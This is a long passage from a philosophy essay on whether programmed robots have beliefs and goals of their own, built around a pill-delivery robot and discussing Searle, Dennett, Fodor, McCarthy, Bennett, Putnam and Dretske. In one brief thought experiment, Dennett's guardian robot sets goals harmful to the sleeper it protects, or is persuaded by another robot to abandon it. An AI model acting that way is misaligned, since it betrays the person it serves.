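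We can do the same to the pill robot. If we rename its belief store G0034 and its goals G0035, it will still go to the second drawer. The same is true if we consistently replace the words "pills" and "drawer" inside the entries. None of these names affects what the robot does, so they can't be what makes the entry a belief, or what makes it about pills. McDermott's test leaves open whether the entry is a belief, but the case for calling it one has to rest on how the program produces and uses it.

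In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) makes the related complaint that BDI's terms have acquired a meaning "related to but not nearly as rich as" their everyday one. For example, a program might represent a belief that a toaster is plugged in and register surprise when the bread doesn't toast. This captures one feature of belief but leaves out how strongly someone holds the belief, how it affects their mood, and what else it gives them reason to believe. Bridewell considers it premature to say that such a program has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

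The names can also suggest more than the program contains. Many BDI systems don't store goals explicitly. A pill robot built this way might have a plan for what to do at eight o'clock but no record of the plan's purpose. If the plan failed, the robot could try another way to get the pills to the patient only if a programmer had supplied one.

### Earning the label

To count as a belief, an entry in the robot's memory must be suitably connected to the world. If the number stored there came from a random number generator, it would not be about where the pills are, even if it happened to be right. The entry can sometimes be wrong, since beliefs can be false, but under normal conditions it should vary with where the pills are. For instance, if the robot had seen the pills go into the fifth drawer, the entry should have been "drawer 5".

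The robot also has to use the entry, as Dennett agreed. If only the hospital's auditors ever read a record of where the pills are, that record would not be one of the robot's beliefs, even if it were perfect.

Finally, evidence has to be able to change the entry. If the manufacturer had permanently fixed "drawer 2" in the robot's memory, the robot would keep returning to the second drawer however often it found the drawer empty. We might call this a fixed routine, or perhaps something like an obsession, but the entry would not respond to the world as a belief does. This condition can't be too strict, though. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite research in which committed cult members became more convinced after clear evidence that the cult was wrong. So it is enough that evidence often changes the entry in a sensible direction.

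These conditions are still too broad. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, controls the boiler, and straightens again when the temperature changes. Switch 2 in the reactive robot also meets all three conditions if finding the drawer empty turns it off.

The thermostat and the switch differ from the planner in what happens when the goal changes. Suppose the doctor now wants to stop anyone from taking the pills. The engineers can change the planner's goal to "nobody can reach the pills" and leave the sentence about drawer 2 alone. The robot will then go and lock that drawer, provided it has a description of how to lock things. Switch 2 can only send the robot to the drawer, because it combines information about where the pills are with an instruction about what to do. The engineers would have to rewire it to get the new behaviour.

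A belief should be available for many purposes, including ones that nobody had in mind when the believer acquired it. Representationalists talk of separate boxes to capture this idea. Engineers could test the trained network for it by giving the network an unfamiliar instruction about the pills and checking whether the state that guided its deliveries also guides its response. A dispositionalist would also approve of this test, since a robot that can put its information to new uses has many more of a believer's dispositions. But for a representationalist, good results wouldn't settle whether the network has beliefs, because the lookup robot could produce them too.

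### The queen that comes out too early

Dennett thought that representationalists were looking for too close a match between what we say about a machine and what is inside it. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), a review of Fodor's work, he recalled the designer of a chess program saying that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from its calculations as a whole.

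If the designer was right that the program wanted to get its queen out, a machine can have a belief or desire that corresponds to no stored entry. Dennett thought the same could be true of people.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory had never required an entry for every true remark of this kind. It applied to what he called core cases, in which having a thought is an event in a mental process. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". When the chess program considers a move, it has to represent the position and the move, but the rules for getting from one representation to the next can be built in. Some of them must be, because a machine that had to look up every rule before following it would first have to look up the rule for looking things up, and it would never get started.

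Suppose the program scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out early in the game. In an unusual position, though, bringing out the queen might block the program's other pieces and reduce the total number of squares they can all reach. Somebody relying on the designer's remark would still expect the queen to come out, while somebody who knows how the program scores positions would correctly expect it to stay where it is.

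This favours Fodor, at least for explaining the program's individual moves. The scores and positions cause the moves, while "it thinks it should get its queen out early" summarises how the program usually plays. Dennett could agree, since his patterns allow for exceptions. The two still disagree about whether the summary describes a belief. Fodor can say it describes only a habit, like that of a robot that keeps to the left of the corridor because its planner always tries the left-hand route first.

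That answer is reasonable, but it means that people will often be wrong about what a machine thinks. To an opponent, "it thinks the pawn is undefended" and "it thinks it should get its queen out early" sound like the same kind of remark. Only someone who has examined the program can say that the first reports a belief and the second a habit. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this consequence even for people. They think representations can affect behaviour in such unexpected ways that we should expect everyday judgements about who believes what to fail in a wide range of cases.

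## Does knowing the program make the description less genuine?

Someone who reads a chess program's code may find that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" describes only a habit. John Searle went much further, arguing that once we know a program accounts for everything a robot does, we should stop supposing that the robot believes or wants anything.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail.

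Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself, in Chinese, which he can't read. He sits in a locked room while people pass him stories and questions in Chinese. He uses an English rule book to work out which symbols to send back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. If the rules were good enough, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding or for any other state that is about something.

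Searle's objection goes further than Block's argument, which was only about a machine that looks up its answers. Searle's applies to every program, however sophisticated, because he could follow its rules too without understanding anything.

One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. McDermott said much the same about the clerk in Block's machine. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands, which his opponents deny.

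### A man inside the robot

The pill robot seems better placed than the man in the room, because it deals with pills and drawers as well as words. This is the idea behind what Searle called the *robot reply*. Its defenders think a computer would have genuine understanding if it controlled a robot that could see, move about and handle things.

Searle pointed out that the robot reply already gives up strong AI. If the robot needs a camera and arms to understand anything, running the program isn't enough. Fodor could agree, since he thought a symbol's content depends mainly on its connections to the world.

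Searle also denied that the camera and arms would help. He imagined taking the computer's place inside the robot. On the ward, he would receive slips of paper with Chinese symbols from the clock and the camera, look the symbols up, and send out others that would steer the wheels to the second drawer. He wouldn't know where the slips came from or what they did, or even that he was in a robot. Searle concluded that such a robot "has no intentional states at all" and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

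The example shows that the man has no beliefs about the pills, but not that the robot has none. On Fodor's account, one of the symbols could be about pills because pills cause it to appear in the right way, even if the man handling it doesn't know this. Similarly, the nurse has beliefs even though no nerve cell in her brain knows what its signals are about.

The robot in the *combination reply* behaves indistinguishably from a person, and the computer in its skull simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle had already argued that simulating a brain is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system would produce the right answers, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand them.

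Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the combined robot with intentional states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. The simulated synapses would make no difference, because we would be relying entirely on how the robot looked and acted, and assuming that mental states like ours lay behind its behaviour. If we then discovered that a man inside was producing the behaviour by matching meaningless symbols, we would think of the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle thought we should draw the same conclusion if we discovered a computer running a formal program.

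He contrasted this with how we think about dogs and apes. We credit them with beliefs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. Neither reason applies once we open the robot, because we can then explain its behaviour by its program, without appealing to beliefs, and we can see that it is made of something else.

### Would a complete account of the brain have the same effect?

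Suppose neuroscientists could explain everything the nurse does without mentioning beliefs. They would trace the light that enters her eyes, the signals that pass through her brain and the contraction of each muscle as she walks to the second drawer. If we should stop attributing beliefs to the robot because we can explain its behaviour without them, it seems we should also stop attributing them to the nurse.

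Searle would not accept this. He held that brain processes cause intentional states, so a complete account of the nurse's brain would include whatever produces her beliefs. He thought a program has no power to produce beliefs, because it is a pattern that we could implement in water pipes, or even in toilet paper and small stones, and these are "the wrong kind of stuff". He compared belief to photosynthesis and lactation. A computer simulation of lactation produces no milk, and he saw no reason why a simulation of thinking should produce thought.

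Searle also did not think that intentional states require a human brain. Martians might have them even if their brains were made of different stuff, and so might an artificial machine if it duplicated the relevant causal powers. He considered this an empirical question.

This explains why he treats the nurse and the robot differently, but the explanation no longer depends on our having found the program. It depends instead on whether the machine has the right causal powers, and finding a program doesn't settle that. Searle himself said that people run "any number of computer programs" and can still think. The pill robot is also a physical machine that runs a program, and its chips might or might not have the relevant powers. We can't check, because he never identified them. It is also unclear how we would find out whether the Martians have these powers, if their behaviour can mislead us and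 their brains don't resemble ours.

The comparison with lactation also assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated delivery would leave the patient without pills, but the pill robot makes real deliveries, and an adding machine finds real sums. Whether a program could produce real beliefs depends on whether believing is more like making milk or finding a route.

Searle's argument about the combined robot supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew about the man in the robot. If we credited the robot with beliefs only because we assumed that it worked as we do, learning that it doesn't should make us less confident that it has beliefs, but wouldn't show that it has none.

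### Why ascribe beliefs to a program we can read?

McCarthy, whom Searle singles out in his paper, took almost the opposite view. He thought that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. For McCarthy, an ascription is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, or predict, repair or improve the machine. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, whether or not we know how the machine works.

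He considered the hardest case for usefulness, a program whose complete listing we possess. In principle we could work out everything it will do without mentioning belief. He gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway, which would apply to the pill robot as follows:

- The engineers know the program but usually can't observe its state at a given moment. "It thinks the pills are in the second drawer" may be the easiest way to express what they do know.
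- A simulation of the robot and the ward might run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the ward that nobody has. The nurse can predict the trip without a computer.
- The engineers may be able to conclude that the robot always looks for the pills where it last saw them, which no finite number of simulations would establish.
- Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
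- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find.
- They may be the best way to say how two programs differ. For example, one robot thinks that pills stay where it leaves them, while another thinks that people may have moved them.

McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological because they concern the limits on what we can find out and work out. Searle could accept them all and still deny that the robot has beliefs. He thought people say a door "knows" when to open only because tools extend our purposes. McCarthy needed to say what such ascriptions mean to show that they are legitimate.

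### McCarthy's two kinds of definition

McCarthy thought that some mental terms have a meaning only within an approximate theory. Let *T* be a detailed theory of the pill robot, whose state *s* includes every voltage in its computer. Let *T′* be a rougher theory, whose state *s′* includes only what the robot believes and wants. He wrote *atp*(*s*, *T′*) for "the rough theory applies when the robot is in state *s*" and *corr*(*s*, *s′*) for "*s′* corresponds to *s*". The two theories are related like this:

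- ∀*s* (*atp*(*s*, *T′*) → ∃*s′* *corr*(*s*, *s′*)). Whenever the rough theory applies, some state in it corresponds to the robot's detailed state. It might not apply when the battery is flat.
- ∀*s* ∀*s′* (*corr*(*s*, *s′*) → *f*(*s*) = *f′*(*s′*)). When two states correspond, the theories agree about the quantities they share, such as which drawer the robot goes to.

The rough theory can also contain quantities that correspond to nothing in the detailed one. McCarthy was thinking especially of claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in the rough theory the robot's action depends on where it believes the pills are and what it wants. Then "if it had believed they were in the fourth drawer, it would have gone there" has a clear meaning, because we can change the belief, leave the desire alone and see what follows. In the detailed theory, there may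 be no single way to change just the belief. Perhaps the robot could have had a different belief only if its morning had gone differently, which might have changed what it wanted too.

His own example was two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. One says the student should have bent his knees, and the other says he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing, without having to imagine a whole alternative world in which the student bent his knees.

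McCarthy concluded that a useful concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". If so, an engineer who reads the pill robot's program and can't find its beliefs may just have switched to a theory that has no word for them.

His other kind of definition says when such an account of a machine's beliefs is a good one. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. An engineer who knows the pill robot could define *B* for that robot alone, for instance by saying that it believes the pills are in the second drawer whenever a certain memory entry is 2. McCarthy doubted that anyone could write one such definition for all machines. He proposed a test for definitions instead. He wrote β(*W*, *M*, *B*) for "*B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*". This is a *second-order* definition, because it is about the predicate *B* and not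 directly about the machine. He wanted a good *B* to meet these conditions, as far as possible:

- The machine's beliefs include obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
- They change sensibly and not too fast, through observation, communication or inference.
- They are consistent.
- Together with its goals, they make its behaviour fairly rational, so that it does what it believes will achieve those goals.
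- It believes what it asserts, unless one of its goals involves lying.
- *B* ascribes no more beliefs than it needs. If *B₁* ascribes only some of the beliefs that *B₂* does but accounts for everything the machine does just as well, *B₁* is better.

For some machines, we will also want to include beliefs about their own beliefs. The machine believes *p* in state *s* if *B*(*s*, *p*) is true for every reasonably good *B*, or in symbols, ∀*B* (β(*W*, *M*, *B*) → *B*(*s*, *p*)). The formula must also require at least one reasonably good *B*, because otherwise a machine with none would count as believing everything.

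Suppose someone proposed that the pill robot believes the pills are in the *fourth* drawer whenever the entry is 2. The robot would then be going to the wrong drawer and telling nurses something it didn't believe. We could keep the proposal by adding that the robot wants to avoid the pills and deceive the nurses, but this would get harder the more the robot did. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a code. A very short message may have several solutions, but a long one almost never has two quite different solutions.

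Although *B* refers to internal states, his conditions don't require the machine to store sentences. They mainly concern how its states change and what it does as a result. The program therefore helps make it true that the robot has a belief, but only through the role the robot's states play. This position lies between dispositionalism and representationalism. So reading the program should make us more confident about what a machine believes, because we can check each condition.

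### Thermostats and livers

McCarthy applied his definition to a thermostat, partly to provoke people who thought talk of machine beliefs was sloppy. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He gave it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", which belongs to our language.

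John McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a single thermostat to understand it, but he thought such beliefs describe what many kinds of thermostat have in common, however each measures the temperature. He also found this way of talking useful at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there. In fact, the downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

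Searle replied that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he didn't think a thermostat could have beliefs like these. He also thought McCarthy's claim would be fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind, because if the mind is everywhere, a theory of it can't explain how people differ from thermostats and livers.

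Searle overstated what McCarthy had said. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", but Searle took this to include most of the machines in a room, such as the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy thought it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats, and his rule against ascribing unnecessary beliefs was meant to exclude stones. He also held that a machine could have some mental qualities without others, so it could have a few simple beliefs without being nervous or superstitious.

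But Searle was right to worry about livers. A liver helps keep blood sugar steady by storing sugar when there is too much and releasing it when there is too little. It seems to meet McCarthy's conditions about as well as a thermostat does. A theory on which both have beliefs needs a further way to distinguish them from the nurse.

### One mechanism or many?

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett offers a way to judge whether a description in terms of beliefs is genuine without appealing to what the system is made of. His *unity condition* requires talk of beliefs to bring together otherwise unrelated episodes. In each episode, the system must act as it does because it thinks that this is the way to get a certain thing, and no single mechanical generalisation may cover them all.

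A mechanical generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links a single kind of sensory input to a single kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. We can say that a thermostat tries to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers everything the first does without mentioning a goal. Bennett concluded that the first description is false, though it may be instructive.

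Bennett gave the example of a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. It seems to want the fly. But suppose we learned that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the movement of the tongue. He expected thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

Bennett's view sounds like Searle's reaction to finding a program, but the two differ over what we have learned. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs when we discovered how it works. Bennett replied that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether we know about it, so if the chameleon has no beliefs about flies, it had none before anyone examined it.

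The condition also explains why a complete account of the nurse's brain would not threaten her beliefs. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, imagined a physiologist with superhuman knowledge of an animal's brain. When a predator approaches, the physiologist can predict each movement of the animal's limbs as it climbs a tree. But if his calculations are even slightly inexact, he can't tell whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to get away can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. The brain processes behind these different ways of escaping may have nothing in common that isn't also found behind quite different kinds of behaviour. So each of the nurse's actions can have a complete neural explanation even though no single mechanism explains all the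 things she does to get the pills to the patient.

This is a better reason than Searle's for treating the nurse and the thermostat differently. It applies equally to animals and artefacts, and it makes having beliefs a matter of degree.

The pill robot could pass or fail, depending on its design. The version with a switch for each drawer sees the pills go into a drawer and later drives to that drawer. It fails because this is one mechanism with one adjustable setting. A more versatile robot might learn where the pills are from its camera, from a nurse's remark or by finding the other drawers empty. It might then fetch them itself, ask someone else to do it or look for a key. These inputs are alike in being *evidence* about where the pills are, and the actions are alike in being likely to get the pills to the patient, so this robot passes.

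Even if one planning program produces all of this behaviour, it isn't a single mechanism in Bennett's sense, because it doesn't link one kind of input to one kind of movement. If the robot also carries laundry, the same planner produces those trips too, so a description of how the planner works won't distinguish them from the deliveries of pills. Bennett's condition also doesn't count against a robot with a single memory entry that guides many different responses, since that entry helps make its behaviour so varied.

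Block's lookup robot is a harder case because it easily meets the unity condition. Its table has a separate row for every history, so no single mechanism links what it sees to what it does. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett added that something must entitle us to expect the pattern to continue in new situations. In animals, this is evolution or learning. He remarked in passing that a suitable kind of creation would also do, and the robot seems to qualify, since its programmers chose each row to suit its job. So the unity condition deals with Searle's worry about thermostats, but anyone who agrees with Block will need a further condition to exclude the lookup robot.

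### The blue-minimizing robot

People sometimes find that a machine's program has little to do with the goal they had attributed to it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the writer Scott Alexander described a robot with a camera and a laser. Its program only makes it move forward, sweep its camera around and, when the camera detects more than a certain amount of blue, stop to fire the laser at the blue area before continuing.

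Anyone who watched the robot shoot blue objects would conclude that it was trying to rid the world of them. Perhaps a hospital built it to destroy cancer cells that doctors had dyed blue. Suppose somebody puts it in a room with a grey projector that produces a blue hologram. A robot that wanted there to be less blue would destroy the projector, but this one ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, however many times it enters the room. If somebody covers its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it does nothing to stop them and starts shooting at yellow things.

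Alexander gave the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and may be horrified to see itself shooting yellow objects. The module makes no difference, because nothing it thinks affects the laser. He concluded that the robot is a "behavior-executor" that isn't trying to minimise anything, and that the supposed goal belonged to whoever commissioned the robot.

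The hologram and the lens are persuasive because of what the robot does. Someone who had never seen the code could discover the same thing with a projector and some coloured glass. Reading the code only lets us predict the results without doing the experiments. It reveals dispositions the robot had all along, which are not those of something that wants less blue in the world. A dispositionalist can therefore fully accept this part of the argument. Bennett can too, because a single mechanism links blue light to the laser.

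A robot's code can also be evidence for a description of what it believes or wants. Suppose two pill robots have delivered every dose on time for a month. One robot's code contains only a timer and a fixed route. The other's code would make it look for another route if somebody blocked the corridor, check that it had the right patient, and stop if the patient had already taken the pills. The ward needed none of this during the month, so the nurse couldn't have seen it. Reading the code gives her a better reason to say that the second robot wants the patient to have the pills.

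A different claim is that the robot has no goal *because* it merely does what its program specifies. Alexander comes close to making this claim when he writes that the robot "does exactly what it says in its program". But the second pill robot also does what its program says, and so would a robot that destroyed the projector and removed the lens. If following a program were enough to rule out having a goal, Alexander would not have needed to mention the hologram.

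Wei Dai's comment on Alexander's post makes it possible to separate the two claims. It describes a robot that behaves just like Alexander's but chooses its actions by their expected results. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured squares, assigns a negative value to blue squares and always predicts that shooting a blue square will change its colour. That prediction is wrong for the hologram, so the robot keeps firing at it, as Alexander's does.

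Someone who already knew how both robots would behave in every situation would learn nothing more about their dispositions from the code. For a strict dispositionalist, the code is therefore irrelevant, and either both robots want something or neither does. For a representationalist, the code could still settle the question, because only Wei Dai's robot contains a state that functions as a desire. Even then, it is hard to say exactly what that robot wants because, as Wei Dai pointed out, the world isn't a flat grid of coloured squares.

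## Are a programmed robot's goals its own or its designer's?

Alexander thought the goal of destroying blue things belonged to whoever commissioned his robot. The same might be true of the pill robot, even the version that checks it has the right patient and looks for another route when the corridor is blocked. Perhaps only the people who built it, or the hospital that bought it, want the patient to have the pills.

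### Ziff's argument from programming

The philosopher Paul Ziff defended a view of this kind in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), partly by appealing to language. Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, quotes his remark that there could be a broken-down robot "but not a dead one". Ziff thought that only living things can literally feel tired, so saying that a robot feels tired is a contradiction. He made similar claims about reasoning and having purposes.

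Ziff's other argument was that a robot's programming, and so its behaviour, depends on the whim of its maker (Long 2010, *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*). The maker could have it act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out in pain when someone caresses it. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them. On this view, the pill robot's trip to the second drawer is evidence of what its programmer wanted, since she could just as easily have made it hide the pills under a mattress.

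Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, points out that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on the technology of his time, so better robots alone don't refute it. Several philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, objected to Ziff's argument.

One difficulty is that the programmer's wishes often don't match what the robot is doing. She may be asleep at eight o'clock, and she has never heard of this patient. Suppose she typed a minus sign by mistake, and the robot now reliably hides the pills, which nobody wanted. It waits until the nurses have gone and finds a new hiding place whenever they discover the old one. Ziff could say that the only psychological truth here is that the programmer was careless, but the nurses couldn't use that fact to find the pills.

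### Putnam's reply

Hilary Putnam (1964) discussed related arguments five years later in *Robots*. He asked whether a robot could be conscious, by which he meant that it has feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. He imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as people but is made of different materials.

According to what Putnam called the phonograph-record argument, a robot only "plays" its behaviour as a record plays music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam agreed that a robot with only a library of ready-made routines would be uninteresting. But a robot like Oscar might start out as helpless as a baby and grow up among people. Its programmer would have invented something that could make jokes without inventing the jokes themselves, and would not know what jokes it would eventually make. Similarly,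 a psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology might be hardly better than anyone else at predicting what people will do.

According to the reprogramming argument, which is closer to Ziff's, a robot has no character of its own because someone could at any time reprogram it to do the opposite of what it did before. If scientists did this to a person, giving him a completely fixed set of responses, he would no longer be fully human. Putnam replied that reprogramming need not be so crude. If a brain operation turned a criminal into a good citizen but left him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeon would not have created a monster. Putnam added that because the robot Oscar has the same psychology as a human, people could reprogram it only as far as they could reprogram a human.

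Putnam also thought that these arguments proved too much. They rely on the robot being an artefact whose behaviour its designer settled in advance. As far as we know, people aren't like this, but we might discover that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we would ever say. The arguments would then imply that we had never been conscious.

I think this is a good reply to the claim that a goal isn't the robot's own because its programmer could have given it a different one. The nurse might have become a banker if her parents had brought her up differently, but she still wants to look after her patients. However, the pill robot differs from Oscar. A technician could change its goal in a minute, and the new goal wouldn't conflict with anything else in the robot. The nurse would object strongly to an operation that would make her want to hide the pills, because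 that desire would conflict with most of what she cares about. So a goal may belong more fully to someone who has other beliefs and desires that support it.

### A decision or a discovery?

Ziff also argued, in conversation with Putnam, that whether something is alive, and therefore whether it can be conscious, depends on its structure and not on its behaviour. If something in the garden looked and grew like a flower but turned out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant.

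Putnam answered that we judge plants by their structure because they don't do very much, but that when something acts like a person, how its behaviour is organised matters more. He imagined two robots with the same psychology and the same degree of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. By Ziff's rule, the soft robot might count as conscious and the hard one as a mere machine, which Putnam found as silly as discriminating between people by skin colour.

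But Putnam didn't think he had shown that Oscar was conscious. He imagined robots that build their own robots, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher might know everything about a ROBOT's physical make-up and psychology and still wonder whether it was conscious. Putnam saw no reason to think the philosopher had missed some hidden property. He concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The robots must decide whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow members of their linguistic community, and we must decide the same about robots. Until we do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to count Oscar as conscious.

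Putnam's conclusion applies only once we have a full psychological description of the robot. We still have a great deal to discover about the pill robot, such as whether it would stop if the patient had already taken the pills. We might eventually need to make a decision, but we shouldn't make it before we have discovered these things.

### Original and derived intentionality

Those who side with Ziff often say that a robot, like a shopping list, has only derived intentionality. *Original* intentionality is aboutness or purpose that something has without getting it from anyone else. Its defenders think that our thoughts have it, but that an artefact's purposes are borrowed. Searle says of the door that "knows" when to open that "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

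In the 1980s, Dennett challenged this distinction with the example of a device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state Dennett called Q, which we might describe as "perceiving" a genuine quarter. It also goes into Q when someone inserts certain worthless metal discs. We call those cases mistakes only because the machine's owners want quarters. Nothing in the device itself makes it a quarter-detector that sometimes errs rather than a quarter-or-disc-detector that never does.

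Suppose somebody ships a drinks machine built for American quarters to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 look different from American quarters, but the US mints struck them from the same stock. The machine can't tell the two coins apart. In Panama, it is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it accepts an American quarter, although its insides haven't changed. Dennett thought that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise had chosen the machine to accept quarter-balboas, even its first acceptance of one would count as a correct detection. If the machine had arrived by accident, its first response would mean nothing, though later ones might once people had put it to use.

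Fodor and Searle could accept all this about a drinks machine, but Dennett thought the same was true of people. He imagined taking a man called Jones to a planet where, instead of horses, there are "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell apart from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse or correctly believe that it is a schmorse? Dennett thought there need not be a fact about this, while those who believe in original intentionality think there must be one, even if nobody can find it out.

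In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explained that he had chosen a very simple device so that nobody would argue about what to say about it. Opponents then had to show what more complicated believers have that would settle such questions. Fodor could appeal to his account of how pills and mints cause a symbol, but Dennett thought this account needs purposes too.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

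Dennett's other example was a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years. You put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger, because a fixed installation would be stuck if someone decided to build a motorway through it.

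You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots that guard other sleepers and compete with it for fuel, so it must work out when to cooperate with them. It may set itself goals that take a century to achieve. Some of these goals may be bad for you, despite your best efforts. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and join another cause.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really plans or wants anything. The only real purpose is yours, to stay alive until 2401. Dennett replied that the same reasoning applies to people. Richard Dawkins had described people and other organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. If a machine built to preserve something else has only derived purposes, then our purposes are derived too.

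A defender of original intentionality therefore seems to have two unattractive options. They can accept either that people's purposes are also only derived, or that being built to serve something else doesn't prevent a robot from having purposes of its own.

One objection is that genes have no purposes to pass on. A shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper who thinks about food, but genes don't think about anything, and Dennett himself insisted that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He asked how our literal purposes could depend on merely metaphorical ones, and answered that natural selection still favours designs for reasons. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a pleasant rhythm, although nobody ever represented this reason. He later added that engineers differ from natural selection only in degree, since some dull engineers simply adopt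 whatever solution occurs to them.

I think the defender is right that this isn't borrowing in the ordinary sense. We can say what hearts are for without supposing that anybody lent them a purpose. But the defender now accepts that a process without purposes can produce something that has real ones, and it would be odd if a maker with purposes could not do the same. A couple might have a child because they need someone to run the farm. If the child grows up wanting to run it, that desire belongs to the child, whatever the parents had in mind.

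So the defender needs some other difference between people and the guardian robot. Searle would appeal to the causal powers of the brain, but he didn't say what they are. Long appeals to life. We can make sense of a fly's struggle to get free because we know that flies need to move, feed and escape. A welding robot may also "try" again after missing a joint, but Long thinks that any frustrated intentions belong to the people who run the production line, because robots have no needs or interests of their own for their behaviour to express.

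This is plausible for the welding robot, which would go on welding until it wore out, but less so for the guardian, which has to find energy or stop working. Long could say that only the sleeper needs the guardian to keep working, but suppose the sleeper dies after 200 years and the guardian goes on looking for fuel and avoiding danger for another 200. It would then serve nobody's interests except, perhaps, its own. Long could still deny that it has interests because it isn't alive, but he would need to explain why something that has to keep itself going can't have needs unless it is alive.

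### Functions that come from history

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that the computers of his day lacked something essential, but he thought a robot could acquire it. He began with the problem of error. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is pressing the button, but not when a short circuit makes it ring. If the ring meant only what it indicates on each occasion, it could never be wrong. We can call the ring caused by a short circuit misleading because the doorbell's function is to indicate that someone is at the door. But we gave the doorbell that function, and it would have had a different one if we had wanted to use it for something else.

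Dretske looked for functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, and he thought that learning could provide them. Here is how this might work in two pill robots:

- In the hard-wired robot, a programmer connects the memory entry to the wheels. The entry steers the robot because the *programmer* knew that it would match where the pills were.
- The learning robot starts with many internal states, none of which has much influence on the wheels. One of them happens to change when the camera sees pills go into a drawer. Trips that this state guides tend to succeed, so its influence grows. It ends up steering the robot because *it* carried information about the pills.

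In the learning robot, the connection between the state and the pills helps to explain why the robot now goes where it does. Dretske thought this gave the state a function in the robot's own workings and allowed the robot to have reasons of its own, whereas the hard-wired robot's reasons were its programmer's. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it was first made. He thought the guardian robot would probably acquire some during its first days or years of service.

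Dretske was equally strict about animals. He thought that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that an individual has learned. A newly hatched cuckoo searches the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge, which removes its competitors for food. The chick hasn't learned to do this, so in Dretske's view it doesn't push the eggs out *because* it wants more food.

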